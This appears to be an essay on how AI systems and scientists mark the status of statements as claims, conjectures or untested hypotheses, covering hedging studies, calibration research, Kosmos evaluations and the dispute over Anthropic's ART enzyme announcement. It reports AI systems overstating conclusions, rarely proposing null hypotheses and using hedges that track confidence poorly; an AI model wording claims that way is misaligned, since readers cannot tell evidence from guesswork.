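Bongelli and colleagues counted only the writers' own uncertainty at the time of writing. They excluded sentences such as "Doctor Adler supposes that there is a relationship between smoking and lung cancer", because the writer is stating a fact about Doctor Adler. AI systems often write sentences like this. "Some researchers think that Parkinson's starts in the gut" is a true claim about researchers, but readers can't tell from it what the evidence is. To mark the gut origin as a conjecture, a system has to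 describe the evidence for it as well as say who believes it.

How confidently researchers write varies by field. In *Socio-environmental modeling shows physics-like confidence*, Puy, Bacon and colleagues (2025) counted boosters and hedges in the sentences that reported results in about 755,000 abstracts from 14 fields. Philosophers, classicists and historians used more hedges than boosters, while researchers in all five physical sciences used more boosters. Researchers who model epidemics, water systems or climate policy wrote about as assertively as physicists, whose confidence could simply reflect better evidence. But when Puy and colleagues looked more closely at 2,942 papers on water models, they estimated that about 90% may have reported numbers without rigorously analyzing their uncertainty.

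The counts are rough because the list of boosters includes words such as "accurate" and "efficiency", which often describe an instrument or a pump rather than the writer's confidence. Even so, the water papers are a good reason not to treat a field's usual tone as a measure of its evidence.

It isn't clear whether scientists hedge more than they used to. According to older research that Andow reviews, medical writers roughly doubled their use of shields between 1930 and 1995, but hedging overall did not increase. Bongelli and colleagues at first found no significant trend in their 80 articles. After adding articles from 2013 and accounting for article structure, they concluded that uncertainty had declined. Puy and colleagues found that writing in the physical sciences and modelling fields has become more assertive over the past thirty years, while writing in the humanities has hardly changed.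 These researchers counted different things in different kinds of text, so their results don't necessarily conflict.

### Hedging out of politeness or caution

Writers also hedge for reasons that have nothing to do with their evidence. A flat assertion leaves readers little room to disagree, so "we suggest that" can be a courtesy to colleagues who hold another view. Andow quotes the linguist Greg Myers, who describes such hedges as a way to present a claim as provisional until the research community accepts it. Hedges can also signal modesty, and the chemist Robert Boyle used them this way in the seventeenth century. They protect the writer too, because someone who wrote "may" has less to take back if the result is wrong. Hyland's classification separates hedges about the content from those that serve the writer or the reader.

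A reader usually can't tell whether an author wrote "may" because the evidence is thin or just to keep a reviewer happy. Andow argues that this politeness is good for academic discussion, and he may well be right about discussions between colleagues. But a chatbot answering a stranger's question has no rival to placate, and if it adds a polite hedge to a well-supported finding, it makes the finding seem less certain than it is. A model that learned to write from scientific papers has probably picked up many of these polite hedges.

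### A separate place for speculation

Moving speculation to its own part of a paper avoids some of this noise. The life sciences journal eLife introduced an optional "Ideas and Speculation" subsection in the Discussion section. Its editors explain that reviewers often made authors remove ideas that arose from the data but were not yet well supported. Discussion sections were left with only the most obvious conclusions, and readers missed the thoughts of the people who knew the data best. The editorial board disagreed widely about whether the journal should act.

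Reviewers check the subsection only for factual errors, clarity and relevance to the paper. They don't ask whether the data justify the ideas, which is one of their main questions about the rest of the paper. Readers can therefore infer from the heading what standard the text has met, which they can't do from a word like "may". But the subsection is optional, so a Discussion without one may still contain speculation. The subsection also groups well-supported conjectures with unlikely ones.

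Even in labelled speculation, eLife bars anything that readers could interpret as a suggestion for clinical practice. This seems sensible, since a doctor or patient may act on an idea however clearly the author has labelled it. Under the same rule, an AI system could propose testing the invented bacterial enzyme in mice, but could not suggest that patients take antibiotics to kill the bacteria.

### Exploratory and confirmatory results

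Scientists also label results according to whether they had the hypothesis before they saw the data. In *preregistration*, researchers deposit a dated plan of their hypotheses and analyses before they begin. They can then report the planned analyses as *confirmatory* and any others as *exploratory*.

The distinction matters because anyone who searches a dataset for long enough will find patterns that arose by chance. Suppose a team tests 20 unrelated false hypotheses, and each test has a 5% chance of a false alarm. The probability of at least one false alarm is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. If the team reports only a false alarm and presents it as a prediction made in advance, readers will think the risk of a false alarm was 5%.

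An exploratory result can be strong evidence. The p-value for SOD2 was so small that even if Kosmos had tried a million analyses, chance would be very unlikely to produce a result that extreme. A confirmatory result can also be poor evidence if the study was small or badly designed. The label doesn't settle a statement's status, but it prompts readers to ask how many other analyses the researchers tried.

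AI systems could show more easily than people can whether a hypothesis came before or after the data. A system can save its hypotheses with a time stamp before it opens the data, and log every analysis it runs. Its report could then state whether a result came from the only analysis it ran or was the best of 400. This works only if the log is complete and the system had no earlier access to the data, for example through published papers in its training text.

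### The dispute over speculative mathematics

In the early 1990s, physicists working on string theory and related subjects produced many mathematical ideas, often with no interest in proving them. Jaffe and Quinn welcomed the ideas, but in *Theoretical Mathematics* (1993) they proposed rules to ensure "truth in advertising". In a speculative paper, authors should write "conjecture" instead of "theorem", "predict" instead of "show" and "supporting argument" instead of "proof". Ideally the title should contain a word such as "speculative", so that any paper that cited it would repeat the warning. Authors who cite a statement from the text can easily leave out its hedge.

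Much of their case is about credit. A mathematician who proves somebody's conjecture gets recognition, but one who supplies the missing proof of an announced theorem is seen as only filling in details. A premature claim can therefore stop others from doing the work. Jaffe had some experience of this. In 1973 two respected mathematicians, Dobrushin and Minlos, announced that they had proved a widely conjectured result in quantum field theory. Two years later no proof had appeared, so Jaffe and two colleagues resumed their own work on the problem and eventually proved the result in two ways. Dobrushin and Minlos later published a retraction.

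Poor labelling can also lead readers to treat too much as speculative. Jaffe and Quinn report that mathematicians commonly treated any paper by the physicist Edward Witten as speculation, and consider this unfair to his work.

In *On proof and progress in mathematics* (1994), Thurston objected that Jaffe and Quinn had put mathematics on a single scale from speculation to rigour. In his view, mathematicians produce human understanding, and dividing them into speculators and provers perpetuates the myth that progress consists of theorems. His own career provides some evidence against Jaffe and Quinn's view that claims without full proofs discourage others from working in a field. As a young man he proved a series of major theorems about foliations, a topic in geometry, and published the most important ones in the conventional way. Mathematicians left the field anyway. He thinks the papers were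 too hard to learn from and that he had left too little credit for others to earn. If he is right, proved results can also drive people out of a field, and labelling speculation would not have prevented it in this case.

Jaffe and Quinn had also complained that Thurston never fully published the proof of his geometrization theorem, which concerns the shapes of certain three-dimensional spaces. He answered that he had a complete proof and had checked it at length, but that hardly anyone at the time had the background to follow it. He could therefore claim the theorem, while someone who had only his early notes could reasonably treat it as a conjecture. An AI system can be in the same position if it has evidence that its readers can't inspect. A mark such as "proved, but nobody else has checked the proof" would be more useful to them than "proved" or "speculative".

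Atiyah, in *Responses to “Theoretical Mathematics”*, agreed that mathematicians should distinguish proofs from looser arguments, but he feared the approach would condemn the subject to "an arthritic old age". In the same collection, the historian Jeremy Gray raised two practical problems. An author who sincerely believes a guess is proved will call it a theorem, and an expert reviewer may agree. And if journals published unproved work under its own label, good mathematicians might stop trying their hardest to find proofs. Both problems apply to AI systems. A system can be wrong about its own evidence, and one that can label anything "for testing" may list ideas it could have checked in a minute.

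In *Response to comments on “Theoretical mathematics”*, Jaffe and Quinn answered that labelling speculation as speculation doesn't suppress it. They accepted that few of their critics had suffered from the problem themselves. But they pointed to Gray's observation that people far from the main centres of research are at a disadvantage, and added that most mathematicians have to rely on the published literature. This is a good argument for labelling speculation in AI answers, because many readers of those answers are outside the field.

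Andrew Wiles's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem was a test of both views during the debate. Thurston pointed out that experts had quickly come to believe the proof because of its main ideas, long before anyone could check the details. Jaffe and Quinn noted in December 1993 that the details were still inconclusive. The proof did have a gap, which Wiles repaired the following year with Richard Taylor's help. The experts were right about the theorem, but until the repair, "announced" would have been a more accurate label than "proved".

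### Separate scales for evidence and likelihood

Climate scientists use more than one scale. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) assesses climate research for governments, and Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues (2010), in *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report*, set out a vocabulary for its authors. They rate the evidence for a finding as limited, medium or robust, and the level of agreement as low, medium or high. From these two ratings they can derive a level of confidence, from very low to very high. If they can also put a probability on an outcome, they can use terms with fixed meanings:

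| Term | Probability |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

Several of the rules would suit an AI system. Authors should not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge, so someone with no data can't present that as a 50% probability. They can state findings as plain facts when the evidence is overwhelming, which guards against overmarking. They should also explain in the text how they judged the evidence. If one finding depends on another, they should rate the two separately. For example, the enzyme hypothesis about Parkinson's assumes the disease starts in the gut, so it can't be more probable than that assumption.

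The scales confuse even the people who use them. Janzwood (2020) interviewed IPCC authors for *Confident, likely, or both* and found that they understood the likelihood terms in two different ways. One IPCC report states that Arctic sea ice "very likely" decreased in every month of the year between 1979 and 2018. This could mean that the report's authors are at least 90% sure of the decrease. It could also mean that a particular statistical analysis gave a probability of at least 90%, which leaves open how far to trust that analysis.

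The IPCC's uncertainty terms have also become more frequent. Janzwood counted about 11 per page in the summaries of two special reports from 2019, compared with an average of 4.3 in the Fourth Assessment Report of 2007. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a book about the IPCC, describes this language as highly specialised. People who ask an AI system a question won't have studied a guidance note first, so the system should state what a number refers to. For example, it could write that there is "a 70% chance that SOD2 lowers T1, allowing for possible flaws in the method".

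### One answer in four formats

The constructed answer about Parkinson's disease presented a textbook fact, a contested idea and an invention all as claims. With *inline hedges*, it could read:

> In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine die in the substantia nigra, part of the midbrain. Some evidence suggests that in many patients the disease starts in the gut and reaches the brain along the vagus nerve. It would be worth testing whether a bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers it by cutting the protein alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together.

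This adds ten words and is still easy to read. Each mark is part of its sentence, so anyone who copies the sentence unchanged also copies the mark. The wording has to be this explicit. If the system had written that the disease "may" start in the gut and that an enzyme "could" trigger it, readers might have been no better than Light and colleagues' annotators at telling which idea was more speculative. "Some evidence" is still vague because it leaves out what the evidence is and how strong it is.

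*Status tags* go in front of each sentence:

> Claim: In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine die in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain.
>
> Conjecture: In many patients the disease starts in the gut and reaches the brain along the vagus nerve.
>
> For testing: A bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers the disease by cutting the protein alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together.

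Tags add only four words, and software can easily find and count them. But readers have to learn what "conjecture" means here, and a tag covers the whole sentence even if only part of it is speculative. Dong, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Shall We Trust All Relational Tuples by Open Information Extraction*, point out the same problem for software that extracts facts from text, since a speculative sentence can contain statements that are not speculative. In one of Light and colleagues' examples, researchers report that curcumin, a compound in turmeric, reduces the activity of three genes in breast cancer cells, then speculate that this "may underlie" a protective effect. In the Parkinson's answer, the tag "for testing" also covers the idea that fragments of alpha-synuclein can clump together, which laboratory studies support. A system can avoid this by splitting such sentences, but the result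 may be choppy.

A *separate block* follows eLife's approach:

> In Parkinson's disease, neurons that produce dopamine die in the substantia nigra, a part of the midbrain.
>
> *Ideas and speculation*
>
> In many patients the disease starts in the gut and reaches the brain along the vagus nerve. A bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers it by cutting the protein alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together.

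With a three-word heading, readers who want only established facts know where to stop. This works best in a long answer that is mostly established fact. Here, though, a conjecture and an idea with no support share one heading, and both are still worded as claims. Anyone who pastes the enzyme sentence alone into an email loses the heading. Putting conjectures in a separate block can also separate them from the findings they are supposed to explain.

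A *structured entry* gives each speculative statement its own set of fields. The fact about dopamine neurons can stay in ordinary prose. The probabilities here are made up for illustration:

| Field | Gut origin | Bacterial enzyme |
|---|---|---|
| Statement | In at least a fifth of patients, Parkinson's starts in the gut and reaches the brain along the vagus nerve. | A bacterial enzyme in the small intestine triggers Parkinson's by cutting alpha-synuclein into fragments that clump together. |
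| Status | Conjecture | Hypothesis for testing |
| Probability | 40% | Below 1% |
| Support | Alpha-synuclein clumps in some patients' gut nerves; less Parkinson's after vagus nerve surgery in some registry studies | None |
| Non-claim | This does not show that surgery on the vagus nerve would prevent Parkinson's. | This does not show that such an enzyme exists or that antibiotics would help. |
| Decisive test | Follow older people for years with gut biopsies and brain scans. The conjecture is wrong if fewer than a fifth of those who develop Parkinson's had clumps in the gut first. | Screen bacteria from the small intestine for enzymes that cut alpha-synuclein. If a thorough screen finds none, drop the idea. |

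This is by far the most informative format, but it expands two sentences totalling 36 words to about 150. It is also the hardest to fill in honestly. "Many patients" had to become "at least a fifth", because "many" is too vague to assign a probability to. Readers may still wonder whether the 40% came from a calculation or a hunch. A system that has to fill every field may invent a number, so the format should accept "no basis for an estimate". The tests are also better at refuting the hypothesis than confirming it. Finding clumps in the gut first would support a gut origin but would not prove that the disease had travelled along the vagus nerve.

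Structured records for scientific statements don't always have a field for the statement's status. *Towards medical knowmetrics* (Li, Peng and Du, 2021) explains that a *nanopublication* stores a statement and its source in machine-readable form, but doesn't record whether the statement was a conclusion from a new experiment, a citation of earlier work or only a hypothesis. One of the paper's examples of a machine-readable statement, "hydroxychloroquine treats Covid-19", has nowhere to put "may". Another format, the *micropublication*, can include the evidence and any objections, but it leaves the main statement in ordinary language, which is harder for software to process.

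Explicit inline hedges are probably the best default for a short answer to a general reader, because they need no explanation and are part of the sentence they qualify. A research system that reports 100 claims could tag them all and write full entries only for the few hypotheses that someone might pay to test.

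## Whether AI systems' wording matches the support for their hypotheses

A tag or a careful verb helps readers only if the system chooses the right one for each statement. Some researchers have measured how often statements in AI research reports are accurate, and others have measured whether models hedge more when their confidence is lower. The two groups used different kinds of text, so combining their results takes some guesswork.

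Systems that generate hypotheses typically work in a loop. Someone gives the system a goal and often a dataset. Agents, which are copies of a language model that can use tools, then search the literature and analyse the data. The system proposes explanations for what they find, criticises the proposals, ranks those that remain and writes up the best. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture machines* describes agents that split a goal into steps, run several processes in parallel and correct errors as they go. Kosmos, the system behind the SOD2 result, runs up to ten search and analysis tasks per cycle. It summarises the results in a shared record, which it uses to choose the next tasks. Once it assesses the objective as met, it turns the record into three or four reports. A sentence in one of these reports may come from an analysis, a published paper or the system's own attempt to connect the two,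 and its grammar will be much the same in each case.

### Interpretations hold up less often than calculations

Mitchener and colleagues took 102 statements from three Kosmos reports and sorted them by origin. Expert scientists then tried to reproduce each statement with their own analysis or find support for it in the literature. They could not see Kosmos's code or the papers it cited. The counts below are the ones that fit the published percentages, and the ranges are 95% confidence intervals calculated from those counts.

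| Origin of the statement | Supported | Implied count | Plausible range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data analysis | 85.5% | 47 of 55 | 74–92% |
| Literature | 82.1% | 23 of 28 | 64–92% |
| Synthesis of the two | 57.9% | 11 of 19 | 36–77% |
| All | 79.4% | 81 of 102 | 71–86% |

The figure for synthesis is very imprecise because it rests on 19 statements. If synthesis statements were as reliable as the others, a gap this large would arise by chance about 2% of the time. That calculation treats the statements as independent, which probably overstates the evidence for a gap because they come from only three reports. Kosmos's interpretations are probably less reliable than its calculations, but 57.9% is too uncertain to quote as a stable property of the system.

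The experts could answer only "Supported" or "Refuted", and were to choose "Refuted" if their own work gave a different result. That rule makes sense for a calculation but suits an interpretation poorly, because the usual problem with an interpretation is that the evidence doesn't settle it. The experts had no verdict for unsettled statements, which is the category where a conjecture belongs. The verdicts also don't record how confidently a statement was worded, so the score could have been the same if Kosmos had hedged all 19 synthesis statements with "may" or introduced them all with "we demonstrate that".

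In one run, Kosmos drew a stronger conclusion than its analysis supported. It received measurements of small molecules in the brains of mice, including some mice that researchers had cooled in a way that protects the brain from injury. In the cooled mice, levels of the precursors of nucleotides (the building blocks of DNA and RNA) had fallen and levels of finished nucleotides had risen. This pattern fits *salvage*, in which cells recycle old material instead of making nucleotides from scratch. Kosmos tested the rival explanation, new synthesis, by checking whether levels of finished nucleotides rose and fell with those of the starting materials for new synthesis. It found no strong relationship and ruled new synthesis out.

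For the 15 molecules that changed most, Kosmos's estimates agreed almost perfectly with the original researchers' (R² = 0.998). But Mitchener and colleagues don't consider the conclusion about new synthesis definitive, because the data contain only steady levels of each molecule, and judging a pathway's activity requires measurements over time of how fast material flows through it. It would have been fair to claim that the data fit recycling better than new synthesis, but "recycling explains the increase" is a conjecture.

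At the overall accuracy rate, a Kosmos narrative with 25 statements would contain about five wrong ones, and the reader wouldn't know which. It would help to mark where each statement comes from. Kosmos already links every statement to code or a publication, so it has most of what it needs to add "our interpretation" where a sentence goes beyond both. The label is crude, since some interpretations are much better supported than others, but it would show the reader which sentences to be suspicious of.

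Language models also struggle to produce true biomedical hypotheses, and their false ones often look plausible. Scoring each step of a model's reasoning by how well existing knowledge supports it helps pick out the true hypotheses. Such a score suits marking better than the model's confidence does, because it concerns evidence. But a hypothesis that goes beyond existing knowledge may score badly just because nobody has studied it.

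### Ideas that nearly always predict an effect

*Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science* (Bao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger study, in which language models proposed hypotheses about puzzles from recent preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science. The researchers invited the scientists behind 121,640 preprints to judge hypotheses generated from their own papers. The 6,749 scientists who took part supplied 25,139 sets of ratings, covering novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea.

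Every model proposed *null hypotheses* far less often than people did. A null hypothesis here predicts that an expected effect is absent, for example that SOD2 in the blood has no effect on scarring in the heart. Leaving out null hypotheses can mislead readers even if every idea is labelled correctly. Suppose a system lists ten ways in which gut bacteria might cause Parkinson's disease and labels all ten "for testing". If the list omits the possibility that gut bacteria have nothing to do with the disease, it implies that one of the ten is probably correct. The null is often the strongest alternative to a conjecture, and a reader who doesn't see it will tend to overrate the conjecture.

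Bao and colleagues found a similar pattern in published work. Across 39 million papers from 2010 to 2025, the share with no null statements rose after ChatGPT's release. The timing is consistent with AI influence but is weak evidence for it. The study's direct comparison of models with people is more convincing.

The models without step-by-step reasoning converged on similar hypotheses, while the reasoning models' hypotheses were as diverse as the human authors'. So a system can offer varied hypotheses and still rarely propose that there is no effect.

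The ratings also raise doubts about the ranking step, in which many systems use a language model to score ideas before reporting the best ones. Bao and colleagues found that such judges gave scores in a narrow band just above the middle of the scale and strongly favoured AI-generated hypotheses for novelty. Widely used automatic measures of novelty agreed only weakly with the experts. A system that turned these scores into marks would describe nearly every idea as fairly promising and quite new, so the marks would be about as useful as one disclaimer over the whole answer.

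Human ratings are an imperfect standard too. Scientists preferred probable, familiar hypotheses to novel ones, and senior scientists were less willing to pursue any AI hypothesis, however they had rated its quality. Only about one scientist took part for every 18 preprints whose authors were invited. Participants rated answers to a puzzle they had already written a paper about, so they were well placed to spot mistakes but perhaps unsympathetic to rival explanations. Their "probability of being true" ratings recorded expert opinion and did not test the hypotheses.

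### Whether hedges follow a model's confidence

A model could word its statements well even if many of them were wrong, provided that it hedged the ones less likely to be true. In *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, Liu and Cohan (2026) tested whether 13 models do this on 11 sets of questions. They told each model to answer briefly and, when unsure, to use at most one uncertainty phrase per sentence.

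They needed an estimate of the model's internal confidence that didn't depend on its wording, so they asked each question again several times. Another language model then judged whether the new answers contradicted each sentence of the original answer:

confidence in a sentence = 1 − (number of new answers that contradict it ÷ number of new answers).

If a model writes "I think the treaty dates from 1848" and 5 of 20 further answers give another year, its confidence in that sentence is 0.75. Liu and Cohan averaged this figure over all the sentences in which a model used "I think" on a given set of questions, and called the result the phrase's *marker internal confidence*.

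This is a lenient test of faithful marking because it lets a model use words with its own meanings. A model that wrote "perhaps" whenever it was 95% confident would mislead most readers, but it would pass if it did so consistently.

The models weren't consistent enough in how much confidence they attached to a phrase. Within one set of questions, a phrase's average confidence was a reasonable guide to new sentences that contained it, with typical errors of 0.08 to 0.16 on a scale from 0 to 1. On a different set of questions, the errors grew to between 0.12 and 0.29, with GPT-5's rising from 0.11 to 0.26. All 13 models also tended, some only slightly, to attach higher confidence to the same phrase on questions where they were more accurate. "Probably" therefore means something different in an easy subject than in a hard one, and a researcher who has learned to read a system's hedges in chemistry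 can't rely on that experience in immunology.

The models' average confidence was also very similar from one phrase to another, even though their confidence in individual sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. A model might therefore use six different hedges with little difference in confidence between them.

Most models ranked their phrases in roughly the same order from one set of questions to another. Much of this agreement came from sentences with no hedge, which Liu and Cohan had counted as another kind of marker. When they left those sentences out, the rank correlation fell from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B. The correlation for Qwen3-1.7B, a much smaller model, stayed at nearly 0.8, so size doesn't explain the difference.

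So readers can learn something from whether a statement is hedged, but much less from which hedge it uses. The same was true of the human-written hedges that Light and colleagues' annotators read. When an AI system has to separate conjectures from hypotheses offered for testing, it would therefore be safer to give the model two fixed phrases with stated meanings than to let it pick freely among "may", "might" and "possibly".

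Gemini 3.1 Pro had among the smallest errors of any model, but it ranked its phrases less consistently than the rest, with a correlation of only 0.32. This is probably because nearly all its phrases went with about the same confidence, which makes the confidence behind any phrase easy to predict but the phrases nearly useless for telling statements apart. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5 are no longer their developers' strongest models, and newer ones may do better.

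Another weakness of repeated sampling is that it measures how stable an answer is. Stability is a decent stand-in for confidence about a date or a name, but a poor guide to whether a new idea is a conjecture or a guess. A model that invents the same bacterial enzyme every time someone asks about Parkinson's will get a confidence of 1, although it has no evidence. And a model that offers five compatible mechanisms in five answers will never contradict itself.

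### Words, numbers and hidden probabilities

Liu and Cohan compared wording with internal confidence. In *Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs*, Terranova, Birch and Ross (2026) tested calibration by comparing several expressions of confidence with whether the answers were right.

To include hedges in the comparison, Terranova and colleagues had to turn phrases into numbers. They used GPT-5 mini to write the same correct answers with different degrees of confidence, in seven languages. Native speakers then gave the lowest and highest confidence that the AI seemed to have in each answer. The researchers fitted a probability distribution to these ranges and built software that estimates the confidence a new phrase conveys from the most similar rated phrases. This method captures the vagueness of hedges better than a rule that "likely" always means 70%.

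They then put 1,000 multiple-choice questions in each language to the models and recorded four signals. From best to worst calibrated, these were:

- the probability that the model internally assigned to its chosen option, as a share of the total for all the options
- how often the model gave the same answer when asked repeatedly
- the confidence expressed by its hedge
- the percentage that it stated when asked for a number

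The models' internal signals were better calibrated than the uncertainty they expressed in words. Every signal the researchers used was less well calibrated in the other languages than in English. *Instruction tuning*, the later training that teaches a model to follow requests, improved the calibration of what the models said but worsened that of the internal signals.

Stated numbers ranked last, which is a problem for anyone designing a structured entry with a "probability" field. A figure such as "40%" looks more exact than "some evidence suggests", but in this experiment it was less trustworthy. A system that must give a number would do better to derive it from repeated sampling or from past success on similar statements, and to say so. Even then, Terranova and colleagues' main comparison used questions with a short list of options, one of which was correct. Nobody can write that list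 for an open scientific question, and the model may never consider the true explanation. Good calibration on an exam is therefore weak evidence of good calibration on hypotheses.

### Hesitation without doubt

Models also produce language that sounds uncertain without marking anything. Bakhshi (2026), in *Saying More Than They Know*, calls this *performed hesitancy*. He tried to measure it using counts from 75 essays by human experts, 75 by other human writers and 75 by four language models. The human essays all predate ChatGPT, and the models wrote on topics taken from the experts' essays.

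Bakhshi's scheme treats a marker as genuine if it ties a statement to some basis or limits its scope. His example of a well-proportioned sentence is "Some studies suggest that sleep deprivation may impair consolidation of declarative memory." It mentions the source of the evidence, weakens the verb and restricts the statement to one kind of memory. Performed hesitancy sounds uncertain but neither gives a basis for the statement nor limits its scope. It covers remarks about how complex a subject is, and comments about the difficulty of knowing if they don't say what is unknown. A trained person or a language model records the markers in each sentence of an essay, and the number of markers divided by the number of sentences gives a density.

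Performed hesitancy was twice as dense in the models' essays as in the human ones. In the Parkinson's answer, it might read "The origins of this disease are deeply complex, and certainty remains elusive," which still wouldn't help a reader tell the gut hypothesis from the invented enzyme.

The comparison has a fairly large flaw. Bakhshi told the models to take a clear position, acknowledge a counterargument and engage honestly with uncertainty. The human writers had received no such instructions, so some of the models' extra hesitancy may come from doing as he asked. The texts were also opinion essays, and scientific reports may be different. Still, if a model responds to a request for honesty about uncertainty by sounding troubled, that matters because many developers and users make such requests. "Say which statements lack direct evidence" would be a better instruction than "be honest about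 uncertainty".

The scheme sorts phrases by form, so it can't show whether a particular hedge is sincere. It counts "may" as genuine even when a model inserts it out of habit, as in the enzyme sentence. Bakhshi's count would catch a vague remark about complexity but miss a habitual "may". Liu and Cohan's method could catch the habit, since the word would appear as often in confident sentences as in doubtful ones. A thorough check of a system's wording would need both methods and a comparison with the evidence.

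### The dispute over Anthropic's viral DNA pattern

These problems also appear outside the laboratory. On 23 September 2026, Anthropic announced that its Claude model had found a new enzyme system in the DNA of bacteriophages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Anthropic wrote in *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) that Claude "autonomously discovered" the system, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". People wrote and approved the announcement, so it is evidence about how a company labels its AI's output rather than about how a model hedges.

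The search itself is well documented. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that Anthropic's team gave the agents one brief, to search a database of 1.9 billion protein clusters for new systems built around reverse transcriptases, which are enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. One agent planned and carried out each task and a second reviewed it. Over 21.5 hours and 949 sessions, the agents recovered about 200,000 clusters of these enzymes, scored 3,564 families of possible partner proteins and sent 19 reports to human scientists.

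The announced result came from a side investigation. An agent reading the raw DNA next to an unusual enzyme wrote that it could see a repeating pattern "by eye". It counted the repeats, compared them with known systems and searched the literature before it filed its report. Recul's *Claude found a viral DNA pattern; who found it first?* (2026) mentions that the agent also called the DNA "spectacular". That word is a booster of a sort, but it expresses excitement about the pattern, not the strength of the evidence.

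Anthropic's scientists named the system ART, for array-associated reverse transcriptases. It consists of the enzyme, a partner gene and a long array of evenly spaced repeats. The array looks somewhat like the one in CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists turned into a gene-editing tool. CRISPR's array stores short sequences that guide an enzyme to its target.

The preprint by Yoon, Athukoralage and colleagues, in *Autonomous AI agents discover reverse transcriptases with tandem repeat arrays*, is fairly careful about function. They report that the arrays are highly active during infection and appear as separate units, "suggesting an RT system directed by a repertoire of distinct RNAs". Constantin adds that the team has not shown that the enzyme is active, or that it works on these RNAs. Sorting the main scientific statements by their evidence gives roughly this:

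| Statement | Evidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
| A partner gene and an array of repeats sit next to the enzyme's gene. | DNA sequences | Claim |
| The array gives rise to distinct short RNAs. | Laboratory tests, and published data in which these RNAs made up as much as 8% of one phage's RNA 15 minutes after infection | Claim |
| The RNAs direct the enzyme. | The layout of the array and the RNAs' abundance; no test of the enzyme | Conjecture |
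| ART could become a gene-editing tool. | The few known systems with these features can all cut, copy or paste DNA | Hypothesis for testing |

The bottom row is hard to classify. ART resembles other systems, which is some reason to think that it manipulates DNA, so that part could be called a conjecture. But an editing tool would also have to be programmable and work in useful cells, and there is no evidence yet for either. Anthropic acknowledged that it did not know what ART does. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, nevertheless announced a "Claude-led discovery" and, according to Recul, presented it as a possible new method of gene editing. "Possible" is accurate, but many readers will remember the gene editing better than the qualification.

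Most of the argument was about other words, starting with "novel". Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who used Claude extensively during his doctorate at the University of Copenhagen, says his unpublished work describes the same viral signatures. "It is essentially the same finding," he told CNN, as Recul reports. The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) also reports his statement that his team had been sharing its research with Claude. He doesn't allege that Anthropic deliberately took his work, and says he couldn't demonstrate that it did. Anthropic did not respond to CNN's request for comment. Since his drafts are unpublished, outsiders can't yet compare the two findings.

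If Mestre is right, he has refuted the claim that nobody had noticed the pattern before, but not the claim that nobody had published it. "Novel" can mean either, and the agent's literature search could only support the claim about publication. "We found no published description of this array" would have been true whatever was in his drafts.

Critics also objected to "autonomously". Recul quotes Ilya Finkelstein of the University of Texas at Austin, who said that such systems do "grunt work" very well if specialists direct them, and pointed out that four of the six authors are senior molecular biologists. Mestre also suspects that the search relied on more human direction and prior knowledge than the word implies. Anthropic in effect answers with the record of the run, saying that people supplied the initial prompt and did the later laboratory work. Yoon and colleagues report that session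 transcripts show Claude noticing the repeats by examining the DNA directly. The transcripts are good evidence of what the agents did during those 21.5 hours, but they can't show how much the model had already learned from human research during training, or how much expertise went into choosing this enzyme family and this database. Both sides could accept all the facts about the run and still disagree about whether to call it autonomous.

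Critics objected to the word "discovery" partly because the finding establishes little. MIT Technology Review's *AIを「発見の主体」に据えるAI企業、科学の営みとのずれ* explains that the agents found a pattern around an already known enzyme, not a wholly new sequence. One biologist argued in a widely shared post that finding odd genes next to repeats is often the easy part, and the head of the drug company Eli Lilly endorsed it. Aaron Engelhart of the University of Minnesota told CNN that the results were preliminary and "don't demonstrate gene editing".

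Other scientists were more favourable. Feng Zhang, one of the pioneers of CRISPR, called the work "genuinely intriguing", and Gustavo Sudre of King's College London thought it was a real change that an agent had used its own judgement about what mattered in the data. Anthropic's use of "discovers" also has a good precedent. As the company notes, CRISPR began as an unusual repeat in bacterial DNA, and few people would object to calling that observation a discovery. The trouble is that "discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats" invites readers to think of what CRISPR later became.

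The preprint had hedges where the biology needed them, but none on "novel", "autonomous" or "discover", two of which were in its title. A version that the evidence supports might read: "Claude agents, working from a brief written by our scientists, noticed an array of repeats beside a known type of enzyme. We found no published description of the array. It produces short RNAs, which may direct the enzyme. These findings do not show that the system edits genes."

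## How readers react to marks when they first see them

Careful wording helps only if readers respond to it. The simplest response to measure is whether they rely on an answer or check it. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, asked 25 people in the United States to imagine that an AI agent called Marvin was helping them with trivia questions about obscure capital cities. For each of 106 questions, participants saw only the opening words of Marvin's reply, such as "I think it's...", without the answer itself. They therefore had to decide mostly from the wording whether to rely on Marvin or look the answer up later.

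People relied on the reply nearly 90% of the time when it opened with an expression of certainty, but chose to look the answer up about 90% of the time when it opened with a hedge. A plain opening such as "The answer is" led to about as much reliance as an expression of certainty.

This fits Turri's view that plain sentences normally count as assertions. If an AI system leaves a hypothesis unmarked, most readers will take it as a claim. If it writes that a bacterial enzyme triggers Parkinson's disease, the reader will probably treat that much like a statement of the capital of Mauritania. The system can safely leave textbook facts unmarked, but it has to mark anything less certain.

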